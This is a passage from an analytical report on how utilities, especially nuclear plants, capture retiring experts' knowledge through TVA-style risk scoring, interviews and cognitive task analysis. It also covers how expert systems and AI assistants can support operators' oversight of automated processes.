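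The accounting firm's experience offers some support for this view. The trouble began when managers removed software that had never failed. If they had kept it, the loss of skill might not have harmed the firm for many years. John, who had lived through the disruption, still favored automation because profit margins were so thin. As machines improve, employers have less reason to pay for skills that are needed only when the machines are unavailable.

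But new skills are enough only if they preserve people's ability to oversee the system. The accountants had used the software for seven years and become good at operating it, yet they did not know that it allocated depreciation differences. Daily use mostly teaches people how to operate a system, not what it does. Successors who were also trained to understand what the system does would be much better placed to oversee it.

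AI may also help people learn faster. Fan reviews a trial with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. In another trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse in an exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers did 127 percent better in practice and not detectably worse in the exam.

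These results show that AI does not always prevent learning. They suggest that people learn when they still do the thinking, although Fan points out that the trials randomly assigned only which tool people had, not who did the thinking. The hopeful results also come from people who were there to learn. A junior employee with a deadline has more reason to take the answer and move on. Shen and Tamkin's participants, who were told to work as fast as they could, may be closer to that situation.

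None of these studies measures the effects of retirement and automation together. The accounting firm study comes closest, because the firm automated a task and then lost its expert, but it covers a single firm and relies on people's recollections. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test staff without their tools before and after automation, at workplaces that kept their experts and at workplaces that lost them. The tests would have to start before the experts left, while someone could still grade the answers.

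## Identifying and recording what departing experts know

Before experts leave, an employer can record what they know through interviews, documents, video or software, a process called *knowledge capture*. It takes a lot of each expert's time, and a large utility has thousands of employees, so managers first have to decide whose knowledge to record.

Many nuclear plants assess the risk of losing experts' knowledge with a method from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government. *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment* (Kosilov, 2011) reports that TVA shrank from 53,000 employees in 1980 to under 13,400 in 2006 and hired few beginners during that time. About a third of the remaining staff could retire within five years. TVA began developing its method in 1999, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spread it to other countries through a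 guide, *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006). The method covers retirement and other departures, and includes automation only as a possible remedy.

### Scoring the risk

Under TVA's method, managers score the risk of losing each employee's knowledge, choose how to capture the knowledge most at risk, and then monitor the results. The score is the product of two ratings, each from 1 to 5:

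total risk score = retirement factor × position risk factor

The retirement factor reflects how soon the employee expects to leave. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) asks its staff when they expect to leave, and about 80 percent answer, according to *Knowledge Retention*, its overview of the programme. The position risk factor is a manager's estimate of how hard the employee would be to replace. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006), a lecture named after the IAEA guide, gives the criteria for both factors.

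| Rating | Retirement factor: expected departure | Position risk factor: knowledge the job requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This fiscal year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented; takes 3–5 years to acquire; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third fiscal year | Critical, but partly documented or known to a few people at other sites; takes 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth fiscal year | Important, but documented or known to others on site; takes 1–2 years |
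| 2 | Fifth fiscal year | Covered by current procedures, or not critical; takes under a year |
| 1 | Sixth fiscal year or later | Common; outside recruits need little training |

A score of 20 to 25 is "high priority", and managers must act immediately. They must draw up a plan with due dates that covers how to replace the employee, what knowledge is at risk, what training the successor needs and when the two will work side by side. For a score of 16 to 19, managers need a staffing plan. For 10 to 15, they should think ahead about how to fill the job, and below 10 they need only consider whether it will need filling.

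Only the combinations 5 × 5, 5 × 4 and 4 × 5 reach 20. This keeps the high-priority list short, but it can delay action too long. An expert with a position rating of 5 who plans to leave in the fourth year scores only 15. A successor needs three to five years to learn that job, so too little time may remain once the score reaches 20.

Kosilov describes two TVA specialists to illustrate the scoring, but does not give their scores. One is an expert on electrical cables at all of TVA's nuclear sites and the only person there who can work out why a cable failed. The other analyses how buildings, pipes and fuel racks withstand vibration and fatigue, and shares most of this knowledge with two colleagues.

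Suppose the cable specialist and the structural specialist both expect to retire next year, so each has a retirement factor of 5. The cable specialist's knowledge is critical and nobody else has it, which suggests a position rating of 5 and a total of 25. A manager might reasonably choose 4 because the specialist has kept journals in the technical library, but the total would still be 20. The structural specialist's colleagues can do most of the same work, which suggests a rating of 3 and a total of 15. TVA would write a capture plan for the cable specialist but not the structural specialist.

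However, a manager who thought the structural specialist's unshared knowledge was critical could choose 4, raising the total by one point to 20. The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, its 2017 update of the guide, states that managers also tend to rate good performers too highly and therefore recommends that the management team review the ratings together. At TVA's Sequoyah nuclear plant, new retirement dates in summer 2005 put five more employees on the provisional high-priority list, but the plant decided after a review that none of them needed a plan.

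### From a score to a plan

Once managers have identified a high-priority employee, someone interviews the employee to find out what knowledge is at risk. TVA's questions cover tasks, facts such as useful contacts, and patterns that a newcomer would miss. One question is about sounds or readings that seem to indicate a problem but are routine. Operators need this kind of knowledge to supervise a process.

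The first interview produces only a list. TVA tells employees in its questionnaire not to explain how they do things, because someone will return for the details. Managers then rate each item as 1, 3 or 5 for importance, rarity and difficulty of recovery, and multiply the three ratings. For example, a critical skill (5) that only one person has (5) and that a successor could relearn with moderate effort (3) would score 75 out of 125.

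The interviews can also show that losing an expert is less of a risk than managers thought. Plant managers feared losing a systems engineer whom TVA calls Ron, but each of his systems had two or three other engineers who knew it nearly as well.

TVA can document the knowledge that matters, train someone in it, find another source of expertise or change the equipment so that nobody needs it. In a real case that Boyles describes, a mechanical engineer at the Sequoyah plant scored 20 (5 × 4). The engineer analysed stresses in the plant's pipes with software that only Sequoyah used. A newcomer with an engineering degree could learn the software in about six months, but would need at least two years on the job to answer urgent questions quickly.

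The November 2003 plan called for the successors to receive courses, mentoring and trial tasks, and to build a reference library with the departing engineer. TVA finished these actions in early 2006. The plan sensibly separated learning the software from learning to answer urgent questions. But completing the actions does not show how well the successors then answered those questions.

### What TVA's inspector general found

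TVA's programme won a national award in 2003, and companies including Chevron and John Deere reportedly adopted many of its methods. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006) found that TVA had not fully put the programme into practice. In April 2006, TVA had 41 high-priority positions. Managers had given the human resources department no information about plans to retain knowledge for the 18 positions outside the nuclear division. The nuclear division had reported on its 23, but progress varied, and the inspectors judged that it fell short in both writing plans and carrying them out.

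Because the reports were missing, TVA could not tell from its central records whether the method was working in those 18 positions. Staff there may still have passed on some knowledge, since a manager could have arranged it informally.

The retirement dates were also unreliable. Of the employees who retired in fiscal year 2005, 64 percent left before the date TVA had on file. That date was the one the employee had given or, if they had given none, one based on an assumed retirement age of 56. Human resources staff thought some employees were uneasy about how managers would use their answers, while others did not understand their retirement benefits. The inspectors did not report how early people left. But if an expert with a position rating of 5 planned to leave in four years and left in one, their score would have risen from 15 to 25, and TVA would have had little time to react.

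Employees may also retire later than expected. Sequoyah began in November 2003 with ten high-priority employees, and an internal consultant interviewed all of them. Boyles reports that two retired after the plant had captured their knowledge, and four were dropped from the list because they postponed retirement.

The IAEA's update partly solves the problem of unreliable dates by recommending a plan for anyone with a position rating of 5, however far off retirement is. It does so because experts also resign or change jobs. TVA's 2007 figures show how much difference this makes. Of nearly 12,000 positions, 48 had a rating of 5, but only nine of these were in the high-priority band. Thirty of the 48 had the lowest retirement factor, so they scored only 5 out of 25.

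Eskom's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management* (2024), the standard for South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, requires an interview and a plan for anyone rated 3 or higher on its position scale, which stops at 4, whatever their departure date. It also requires them for anyone with a total of 11 or more. This is safer than TVA's original rule, but a plant with few interviewers may find it harder to carry out.

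#### Did the programme work?

The number of high-priority positions at TVA fell from 41 in April 2006 to 12 in the 2007 figures. This drop is weak evidence of success, because an expert's score disappears from the list when they retire, whether or not anyone has recorded their knowledge. Later retirement dates and lower ratings also shorten the list.

TVA said it would judge the programme partly by whether performance held steady or improved as experienced people left, but its overview gives no figures for this. Kosilov reports a 74 percent turnover of staff in TVA's nuclear group since 1999, so many successors have taken over. Even good performance would not show that knowledge capture had helped without a comparison with similar plants that had no such programme.

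The IAEA suggests counting a programme as successful if, for example, staff fulfil more than 80 percent of their retention plans. Its other suggested measures include the number of interviews and visits to a knowledge website. A plant could do well on all of these even if its new operators failed to recognise a drifting sensor. Even by these easier measures, the IAEA says, "implementation is often a weak point".

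### Risks missing from the score

TVA's method scores employees one at a time, so it can miss the danger of several leaving together. Suppose the structural specialist's two colleagues also planned to retire next year. Each of the three would have a position rating of 3, because the other two share the knowledge, and each would score 15. None would need a capture plan, yet all three could be gone within two years. This could realistically happen at plants that hired most of their staff in a single wave. Kosilov notes that TVA learned from experience that there may be such "pockets" of risk.

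Eskom asks managers to consider whether losing a few employees with middling scores would raise the risk. The IAEA's update offers a better safeguard, a table showing how many people with each skill each unit needs and how many it will have. In its example, a simulator unit needs two people who know licensing and has three, but two are due to move within six months, leaving it one short. Their individual scores might not have shown this, since each had colleagues with the same skill.

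The score also leaves out how much the remaining staff depend on automation. For example, a veteran operator might be able to hold a steam generator's water level by hand. Because the plant has written procedures for this and other licensed operators, the veteran's manager might rate the position 3. The score would then be no higher than 15, even in the veteran's last week. But if the other operators have mostly watched the automatic controller, the veteran may be the only one who can do the job well under pressure. The manager may not know this while the controller is working.

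Automating a task can lower the position rating, which depends partly on how long a replacement takes to train. A replacement may need less training to watch a controller than to do the task by hand. TVA's remedies include "smart" tools and replacing old equipment. These can make knowledge of the old equipment unnecessary, but someone may still have to take over when the new equipment fails, and the rating may not reflect whether anyone is able to do so.

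Managers could correct for this by finding out what the other operators can do with the automation off before rating the veteran's position. They would also need to count how many of the people who can do the job by hand are due to retire at about the same time, since they may well have all joined before the plant automated.

### What different methods record

Most capture plans rely on a few common methods, each suited to a different kind of knowledge.

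| Method | What it records well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exit interview | Contacts, unfinished work, known problems, advice | Judgements the expert makes without noticing |
| Written procedure | Steps for situations that someone has foreseen | How to recognise an unforeseen situation |
| Video | Movements, tools, positions and sounds | What the expert is looking or listening for |
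| Lessons-learned database | Past mistakes and how people fixed them | Skills that prevented trouble, so nobody filed a report |
| Cognitive task analysis | Decisions, and the signs that prompted them | Physical feel, and anything the expert never knew |

An exit interview is the easiest method to arrange. In its questionnaire, Eskom asks what is most likely to go wrong, what shortcuts others should know and what mistakes younger colleagues make. These are good questions, but the answers depend on what the expert can put into words and is willing to share. The IAEA warns that some employees fear losing their status or job if they share what they know.

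*Study of Organizational Knowledge Retention Practices in the Utilities* (Barnfather, McFall and Lucietto, 2021) describes a power plant where most of the senior operators were at or near retirement age. In earlier interviews, operators had been unable or unwilling to give detailed information. The researchers then surveyed staff about how the plant managed knowledge, and 23 of 43 people completed the questionnaire. On average, they responded favourably to every question about data and documents, but unfavourably to nine of 15 questions about expertise and seven of 13 about lessons learned. The survey was small and asked for opinions, but it suggests that a plant can be good at keeping documents and still do little to preserve its experts' judgement.

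Written procedures are useful despite their limits, as the makers of Fogbank discovered when they had few records to work from. These procedures work best for infrequent tasks with a fixed order of steps.

Video is better for skills that are hard to describe. A TVA steamfitter foreman, whom the company calls Byron, could judge whether feedwater pipes were corroding inside by tapping them with a certain wrench in a certain spot and listening. TVA filmed several of these tests and asked Byron to coach other employees. The film shows where he tapped and which wrench he used, and perhaps records the sound. But to learn which differences in sound matter, a successor has to tap many pipes and find out whether they judged them correctly. TVA could have checked the successors by having them tap pipes whose thickness it had already measured.

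### Cognitive task analysis

*Cognitive task analysis* is structured questioning about the decisions in a task and the cues that prompt them. One common form is the critical decision interview, where the expert describes a real incident that tested their skill. The interviewer then goes back through the incident and asks what the expert noticed at each point, what they thought was happening and what else they considered doing.

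An operator who is asked in an exit interview how to spot a faulty level sensor might say, "I check the other sensors." An interviewer using cognitive task analysis would ask what made the operator suspicious. The operator might then recall that the feedwater valve was less open than usual for that power level. Without knowing that sign, a successor might not know when to check the other sensors.

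These interviews are hard to do well. According to Global Cognition, the interviewer has to decide during the conversation which points to pursue, and two interviewers often work together. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends three to six months for a full analysis, typically with more than 15 experts. It is meant for designing tests of surgical skill, so a plant recording one operator's knowledge could probably do less, but it would still need far more than an hour in the expert's last week.

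#### How much experts leave out

Some of the best measurements of what experts omit come from studies of surgeons. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the neck that opens a patient's airway. The researchers filmed the lessons and compared them with a list of 46 steps they had drawn up partly from interviews with three other surgeons.

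| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average share omitted when teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts also explained how to perform an action only 13 percent of the time. Afterwards they took part in cognitive task analysis interviews. They described an average of 44 percent of all the steps before any prompting and 66 percent with prompting. They seem to have left steps out because they had come to perform them automatically. That would be a problem at a power plant too, since an operator who has diagnosed hundreds of faults may no longer notice each decision.

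The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from three people and one short procedure with only five decisions. Some omissions may also be disagreements about which steps are necessary. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review, similarly reports that medical experts omit about 70 percent of critical decisions, but it adds only a little independent support because it draws partly on the same kind of surgical research.

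Even when asked good questions, the average expert left out about a third of the steps. Interviewing several experts can fill many of the gaps. If three people each described two-thirds of a task and their omissions were unrelated, together they would cover about 96 percent of it. Real experts probably overlook some of the same steps, so the true figure would be lower.

This is a problem for TVA's method, which gives its highest position rating to people whose knowledge nobody else has, so there is no second expert to fill the gaps. A plant could partly make up for this by watching the expert deal with faults in a simulator and asking about each decision straight afterwards. It could also have the successor try the resulting instructions while the expert is still there to see where they fail.

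### Whether successors use the records

A successor benefits from a record only if they can find it, understand it and use it when they need it. Eskom requires each department to keep its interview records where the department's managers can reach them, and says that access should be controlled. Restricting access makes sense for an employee's risk score and retirement date, but an operator on a night shift needs to be able to read a colleague's advice about a faulty valve.

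A well-documented failure to use such records occurred at NASA, whose rules required managers to share lessons through an agency-wide database. GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) reported results that represented 192 managers overseeing about 240 programmes and projects. Only 23 percent of those surveyed had ever entered a lesson, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). Managers said they were too busy, and that the database was hard to sift through and did not give them useful lessons. GAO's *NASA*, the full audit published in January 2002, found that most of the managers could not identify a lesson that had helped their programme or project.

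A decade later, in 2012, the NASA Office of Inspector General found that managers "rarely consult or contribute to" the database, although the agency's rules required it. According to *NASA IG*, a news report on the review, 57 percent of the managers of 28 projects that began between 2005 and 2011 had used the database, and 43 percent had contributed to it. The managers called it outdated, hard to use and short of information relevant to their projects.

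The share of contributors was higher than in 2001, but the two surveys covered different groups, so the increase does not show that the database had improved. The inspectors also found that NASA had come to favour other ways of sharing knowledge, so some managers may have learned the same lessons from colleagues. The audits covered project management at NASA and did not measure the effects of retirement or automation.

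A searchable database would probably help a control-room crew even less during a fault, when they may have only minutes to act. Software that answers questions from recorded knowledge could make searching faster, but operators have to suspect a problem before they look anything up. Inexperienced operators may see no reason to suspect a drifting sensor, so they need to know the warning signs beforehand.

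Training can teach people those signs in advance, and it provides the strongest evidence that captured knowledge improves performance. The neonatal review cites a meta-analysis of teaching based on cognitive task analysis, which found an effect size of 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person taught this way did better than about 81 percent of the comparison group. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* cites similar results in hip replacement, where such training shortened operations, reduced errors and helped surgeons position the artificial socket more accurately.

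These are better measures than a count of interviews or database visits because they show what learners could do. But the benefit may not come entirely from the experts' hidden knowledge, since a course built on months of interviews may simply be better prepared than the one it replaces. The results are also little evidence of whether a successor could take over when automation fails, or could still use an expert's interviews years after the expert retired.

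Suppose a veteran explains in an interview that a feedwater valve's position showed that a level sensor was faulty. Instructors can build that fault into a simulator exercise, leave out the alarm and see whether the successor notices the valve. If the plant runs the exercise before the veteran retires and the successor misses the valve, it can ask the veteran what the interview left out.

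## Storing expert knowledge in AI systems

Software might apply a retired expert's knowledge directly to the plant's readings, or at least make the expert's recorded advice quicker to find. In the 1980s, many employers tried the first approach with *expert systems*, programs that apply rules a human specialist has supplied.

### Copying a specialist in the 1980s

Campbell Soup's expert system, built in 1985, worked out how long to cook the company's products. One of the experts behind it, Aldo Cimino, was retiring after 44 years. According to Oravec's *Canning Knowledge*, the company reportedly meant to replace Cimino with the system instead of training apprentices. Apprentices would have been best able to tell when the program was wrong.

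General Electric left a fuller record of its system for repairing diesel-electric locomotives, though without saying whether its expert was about to retire. Its engineers describe the system in Denver Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, the proceedings of a 1983 workshop. The prototype had about 530 rules, which they said partially represented the knowledge of one senior field service engineer. One rule reads roughly as follows:

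*If* the engine is idling, *and* the fuel pressure is below 38 pounds per square inch, *and* the mechanic read it from the locomotive's own gauge, *and* that gauge is accurate, *then* the fuel system is faulty.

The last condition reflects an expert's habit of distrusting a reading until something confirms it. Another rule gave the procedure for checking the gauge, which was to attach a good one and compare the two. The program began with the symptoms the train crew reported, listed the faults that could explain them and looked for evidence of each. It prompted the mechanic for a measurement only when it could not infer the result, and it could show diagrams and video of the parts. An inexperienced mechanic could therefore follow a specialist's diagnosis step by step.

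*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains how developers got such rules from an expert. An interviewer, called a knowledge engineer, watched the expert solve real cases and wrote down the method. The interviewer then tried to solve the same cases by following the written method exactly, while the expert looked for missing or wrong steps. At first, every case exposed something important that the expert had left out. Other experts then worked through the same cases, because one person's method may be unusual. The developers of a system for interpreting oil-well measurements skipped this check and discovered late that their expert worked very differently from others in the field.

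Bobrow and colleagues thought the technology suited routine tasks, partly because developers cannot easily collect test cases for a problem that comes up once every six months. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because an operator may meet some of the most dangerous faults once in a career or never.

Expert systems also needed constant upkeep. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the right parts. It grew from about 700 rules to 3,500 and took more than 50 person-years of work. About a third of the new rules covered new types of computer. Others corrected or refined the old rules. Sometimes a new rule interacted with existing ones, and someone had to redesign the whole set. XCON was still well worth the money, because the company used it on thousands of orders. But if a plant builds such a system to replace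 its last expert, it will have no expert to update the rules.

General Electric moved away from using rules to diagnose locomotive failures. Varma (1999), in *ICARUS*, explains that accurate rules existed for only a small share of possible failures, and that frequent equipment changes made them hard to maintain. The company's new system compared a locomotive's fault messages with about 500 past repairs. The correct repair was among its top three suggestions about 80 percent of the time, excluding repairs with few past cases and repairs that the fault messages could not predict. The system needed less of the experts' time, but a field engineer still had to review every past case, and experts examined the types of repair it kept getting wrong.

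Rule-based systems can stay useful for a long time if people keep updating them. Westinghouse began monitoring power-plant generators with one in 1985, and engineers were still using and extending it thirty years later.

### How a language model answers from plant records

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can use an interview with an expert without anyone first turning it into rules. But it is trained on general text, which may include little about a particular plant. In slides from Idaho National Laboratory, Reeves (2024) gives the example of "CWS", which means "circulating water system" at a nuclear plant but which a model might interpret as "Central Weather Service".

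Developers deal with this through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Suppose an operator asks why a steam generator's feedwater valve is further open than usual. A typical system works like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the plant's procedures, repair reports and interview transcripts into short passages and indexes them.
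2. When the question arrives, the software rewrites it in the plant's vocabulary and expands any abbreviations.
3. It searches for passages that contain the same words, such as a valve number, and for passages with a similar meaning.
4. It ranks the results and passes the best ones to the language model, leaving out lower-ranked passages if there are too many.
5. The model drafts an answer with links to the passages it used.

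If a veteran explained in an interview that a slowly opening valve had turned out to be a sign of a leaking pipe, the operator could read this within seconds. But the system may fail to find the passage or may rank a general description of feedwater valves above it.

Mercier, de Costa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations*, tested an AI assistant at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility that runs nuclear plants. It helped staff use the company's old software for managing repairs, purchases and spare parts. The team compared the assistant with the usual way of searching, using 30 questions and nine participants.

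| Measure | Usual search | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a source that reviewers accepted | 62% | 80% |
| Correct screen found in the software | 61% | 79% |
| Tasks finished without passing them to an expert | 58% | 76% |
| Failed or missing answers | 14% | 7% |
| Median time per task | 14.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

The third row comes closest to measuring whether the assistant can stand in for an expert, but the improvement amounts to about two of the nine people. None of the differences in percentages the team tested was statistically significant. The time saving is large and plausible, though most of the researchers worked for the utility and were testing their own tool. Even with the assistant, one answer in five lacked an acceptable source. The tasks were also office work, so the results provide little evidence about diagnosing a fault in a running plant.

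Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has launched a similar chatbot, Terrier, which searches more than two million documents on nuclear weapons. Most of the people who wrote them have left. The laboratory calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the collection. Its staff first interviewed weapons experts to map how the main concepts relate, then used language models to summarise the documents and pick out keywords, which experts can review. Older scanning software had misread many pages, so the team had to rescan documents. The laboratory's article gives no accuracy figures.

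American nuclear plants are adopting these tools quickly. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, a "virtual assistant" for the US fleet. The company says that NIVA is the first AI platform of its kind available to commercial plants and that industry bodies helped develop it (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). Nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations that year, and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Plants may have good reasons for accepting, but their acceptance doesn't show that the tools' answers are correct.

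#### A language model takes the operators' exam

An exam that American reactor operators had to pass until 2021 gives a better measure of accuracy. It tested general knowledge of plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, and the pass mark was 80 percent. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave 14 past exams to a language model small enough to run on one workstation.

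At first, the model answered 52 percent of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 exam papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other questions from the regulator's question banks, with worked explanations, and let it consult passages from engineering handbooks. Its score rose to just under 80 percent, and it passed eight papers. The training contributed more than the handbooks. The true improvement may be slightly smaller, because the researchers removed exact copies of exam questions from the training material but not reworded versions.

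Hwang and colleagues chose a small model because utilities are often not allowed to send plant documents to an outside company. A larger model would probably do better. But the exam left out the plant's own operating limits and emergency procedures. Human candidates were tested on those in a separate written exam and an operating test. The exam the model took measured textbook knowledge, which is the part of a veteran's knowledge that a plant is least likely to lose when the veteran retires.

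### Diagnosing faults from a model of the plant

PRO-AID, a program from Argonne National Laboratory, works out from physics how each fault would change the plant's readings, so it does not need anyone to have described the fault before. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024), by Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, explains the method.

PRO-AID contains equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in each part of the plant. Every equation links several sensor readings, and the difference between its two sides is a *residual*. For a steam generator, one residual would be:

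residual = feedwater flow − steam flow − rate of increase of water in the vessel

In a healthy plant this is close to zero, apart from measurement error. A residual clearly different from zero means that a sensor or a piece of equipment involved in the equation is faulty. PRO-AID calculates many residuals from different sets of sensors and looks for the fault that would produce the same pattern. Applied to the steam generator, a simplified version would look like this:

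| Check | Level sensor A drifts | Pipe leaks after the flow meter | Flow meter reads too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water balance, using level sensor A | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Water balance, using level sensor B | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Sensors A and B agree | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Flow reading fits the valve's position and the pressure across it | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Each fault has its own pattern. Without the fourth check, however, the program could not tell a leak from a faulty flow meter.

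PRO-AID makes the diagnosis, and a language model then explains it. Dave and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the list of sensors, possible faults and residuals. In their test, staff at an experimental liquid-sodium loop added 10°C to one temperature sensor's reading. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero in a pattern that matched only a fault in that sensor. GPT-4 named the sensor and, when asked, explained that other faults would have produced different patterns.

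This was a single, sudden fault. A slow drift would take longer to stand out from ordinary measurement error. Dave and colleagues give no error rate and did not test whether the explanations helped operators. In another answer, about a healthy sensor, GPT-4 wrote that the readings were becoming less consistent over time, then concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was correct but did not follow from the evidence given. How confident the answer sounded would not have helped an operator decide whether to believe it.

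Argonne National Laboratory says it has since applied PRO-AID to data from two American utilities and used it in studies with plant operators in a full-scope simulator. On its web page, the laboratory claims "unprecedented accuracy" but gives no figures.

The method has an advantage for a plant that is losing its experts, because Argonne says that PRO-AID builds its model from the plant's piping diagrams and no specialist has to construct one by hand. It could also diagnose a fault that nobody at the plant has seen, which the expert systems of the 1980s usually could not. But a piping diagram does not show that a particular valve tends to stick after an overhaul, so somebody who knows this has to add it, or the crew has to remember it.

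### Whether the system can replace the expert

Remer and colleagues hope that self-diagnosing equipment will replace much of what veterans know. That hope is reasonable when one sensor is faulty and several others are working. Unlike most chatbots, a diagnostic program can raise an alarm without waiting for a question.

AI systems are much less likely to help with knowledge that nobody recorded. Terrier could have found the surviving records on Fogbank faster, but it could not have found the impurity that Fogbank's makers never knew about. Software can sometimes discover patterns that experts missed, and Varma suspected that the locomotives' fault messages contained many of them. But software can find such patterns only if somebody measured and kept the relevant data.

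A retrieval system can also return a bad answer that cites a genuine source. Mercier and colleagues list out-of-date procedures among the causes of failure in their pilot. However, removing old documents can discard instructions that are still needed. At Longford, it would have removed the vital instruction about a stopped oil flow, which the newer manual omitted. Deciding which of two conflicting documents to trust takes knowledge of the plant, which the longest-serving staff are likely to have most of.

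Quick access to a veteran's advice helps newcomers, but they are also the least able to spot a wrong answer. Mercier and colleagues expect users to check answers against the linked documents. Users who tend to accept automated advice may skip this step, and someone who does not understand a document gains little from opening it.

None of the tests described here compared a plant's ability to handle faults before and after its experts left. The Canadian pilot measured how well people found information, and the Argonne test measured whether a program found a fault. A plant that let its experts go because of these results would be assuming that these abilities together are enough to oversee its processes.

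### When one system runs the process and explains it

An experienced operator knows things about the plant that do not come from its control system, and this knowledge matters most when the control system is wrong. Suppose one AI system both controls the water level in a steam generator and answers the crew's questions. The level sensor drifts upward, and the system closes the feedwater valve a little. When an operator asks why, it replies that the level was slightly high. This is a truthful account of the decision, but the level was falling. Asking for more detail would produce a longer explanation based on the same false reading.

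A veteran could check the system's explanation against the flow meters and their memory of where the valve normally sits. A successor who learned about the plant mainly by asking the system would have little to check it against. The Finnish accountants who relied on their software's explanations had a similar problem.

PRO-AID avoids part of this problem because it is separate from the controls and checks sensors against one another. But its language model explains PRO-AID's own results, so if the plant model lacks a certain pipe, the explanation will lack it too. Similarly, a statement that the program has ruled out all other faults covers only the faults it can represent. Argonne says PRO-AID recalibrates itself as the plant changes. This reduces maintenance, but such a program needs a safeguard against accepting a slow fault as normal.

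The crew therefore needs some evidence that does not pass through the AI system, such as direct readings from a second set of sensors. It also needs people who know how to interpret that evidence.

### Making the tool useful for oversight

The assistant should link every answer to the exact passage or reading behind it, and show the source's date and whether the document is still in force. It should label a veteran's opinion as opinion, because an operator may reasonably give it less weight than a measurement. It should also be able to report that it found nothing, so that the crew knows to look elsewhere. An invented answer about a feedwater valve, for example, could send them after the wrong fault.

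The best time to test the assistant is before the veterans leave. A plant could ask it about faults they remember and have them grade the answers. Some questions should have no answer in the records, to test whether the assistant makes one up. If it fails because the records are incomplete, the veterans can still supply the missing information. The plant should keep the graded questions and repeat them whenever it changes the model or the documents. Ontario Power Generation similarly ran a fixed set of questions before it released updated documents to users. Staff would also have to maintain the questions, since a correct answer about an analog controller becomes wrong once the plant replaces that controller.

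AI assistants are safer to introduce in training than in the control room. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports that two vendors, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, are adding AI to nuclear simulators for training and analysis. The announcement is not evidence that operators will learn more. Earlier experiments suggest that learning depends heavily on whether trainees still do the thinking, so an instructor might have them name the fault and the evidence for it before they consult the assistant.

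In a simulator, the instructor also knows the true fault and can therefore measure how often the assistant is right and how often trainees notice when it is wrong. An instructor could make one level sensor drift slowly, give the trainees a convincing but false explanation from the assistant, and see whether anyone checks the second one.

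## Training successors before and after the experts leave

Operators usually practise handling faults in a simulator and learn routine operation on the real plant, alongside experienced staff. Japan lost this on-plant training after the Fukushima accident in 2011. All of its reactors shut down, and around 60 percent of those still available were off in late 2024. Veterans kept retiring, and their replacements had no running reactor to learn on. The Japanese case is evidence about how far training can replace experience, but it is weaker evidence about automated plants, because the operators lost their practice to a shutdown rather than to automation.

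### Operators who had never run a reactor

By 2022, about 40 percent of Japan's reactor operators had never run a reactor. Bloomberg's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Revival Threatened by Lack of Workers* cites a newspaper study from March 2024 in which the share ranged from 33 to 58 percent across seven utilities.

Two figures circulate for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant owned by TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO's *International Observers and Nuclear Safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* gives about 40 percent in its account of a May 2024 review, while Nuclear Engineering International reported about 60 percent in April 2026. The figures count different groups, so the difference between them doesn't show that the shortage has grown. TEPCO's *コミュニケーションブースにお越しの皆さまへ*, a question-and-answer booklet updated in January 2026, gives about 40 percent for the whole station and about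 60 percent for Units 6 and 7 alone.

| Group counted | Date | Share with no experience of running a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in Japan | 2022 | About 40% |
| Operators at each of seven utilities | March 2024 | 33% to 58% |
| Technical staff at the Onagawa plant | October 2024 | 36% (51 of 140) |
| All operators at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | May 2024 and January 2026 | About 40% |
| Operators of its Units 6 and 7 | January and April 2026 | About 60% |

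If 40 percent of the station's operators have never run a reactor, and the share at Units 6 and 7 is 60 percent, the operators of the other five units must be more experienced than average. If half of the station's operators work at Units 6 and 7, only about 20 percent of the rest have never run a reactor, and TEPCO could lend some of the experienced ones to a restart.

The figures probably overstate the veterans' current skill, though, because they count anyone who has ever run a reactor as experienced. Unit 6 had last run in March 2012, so even operators who had run it before were returning after nearly 14 years, long enough for some skill decay.

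### What the operators did instead

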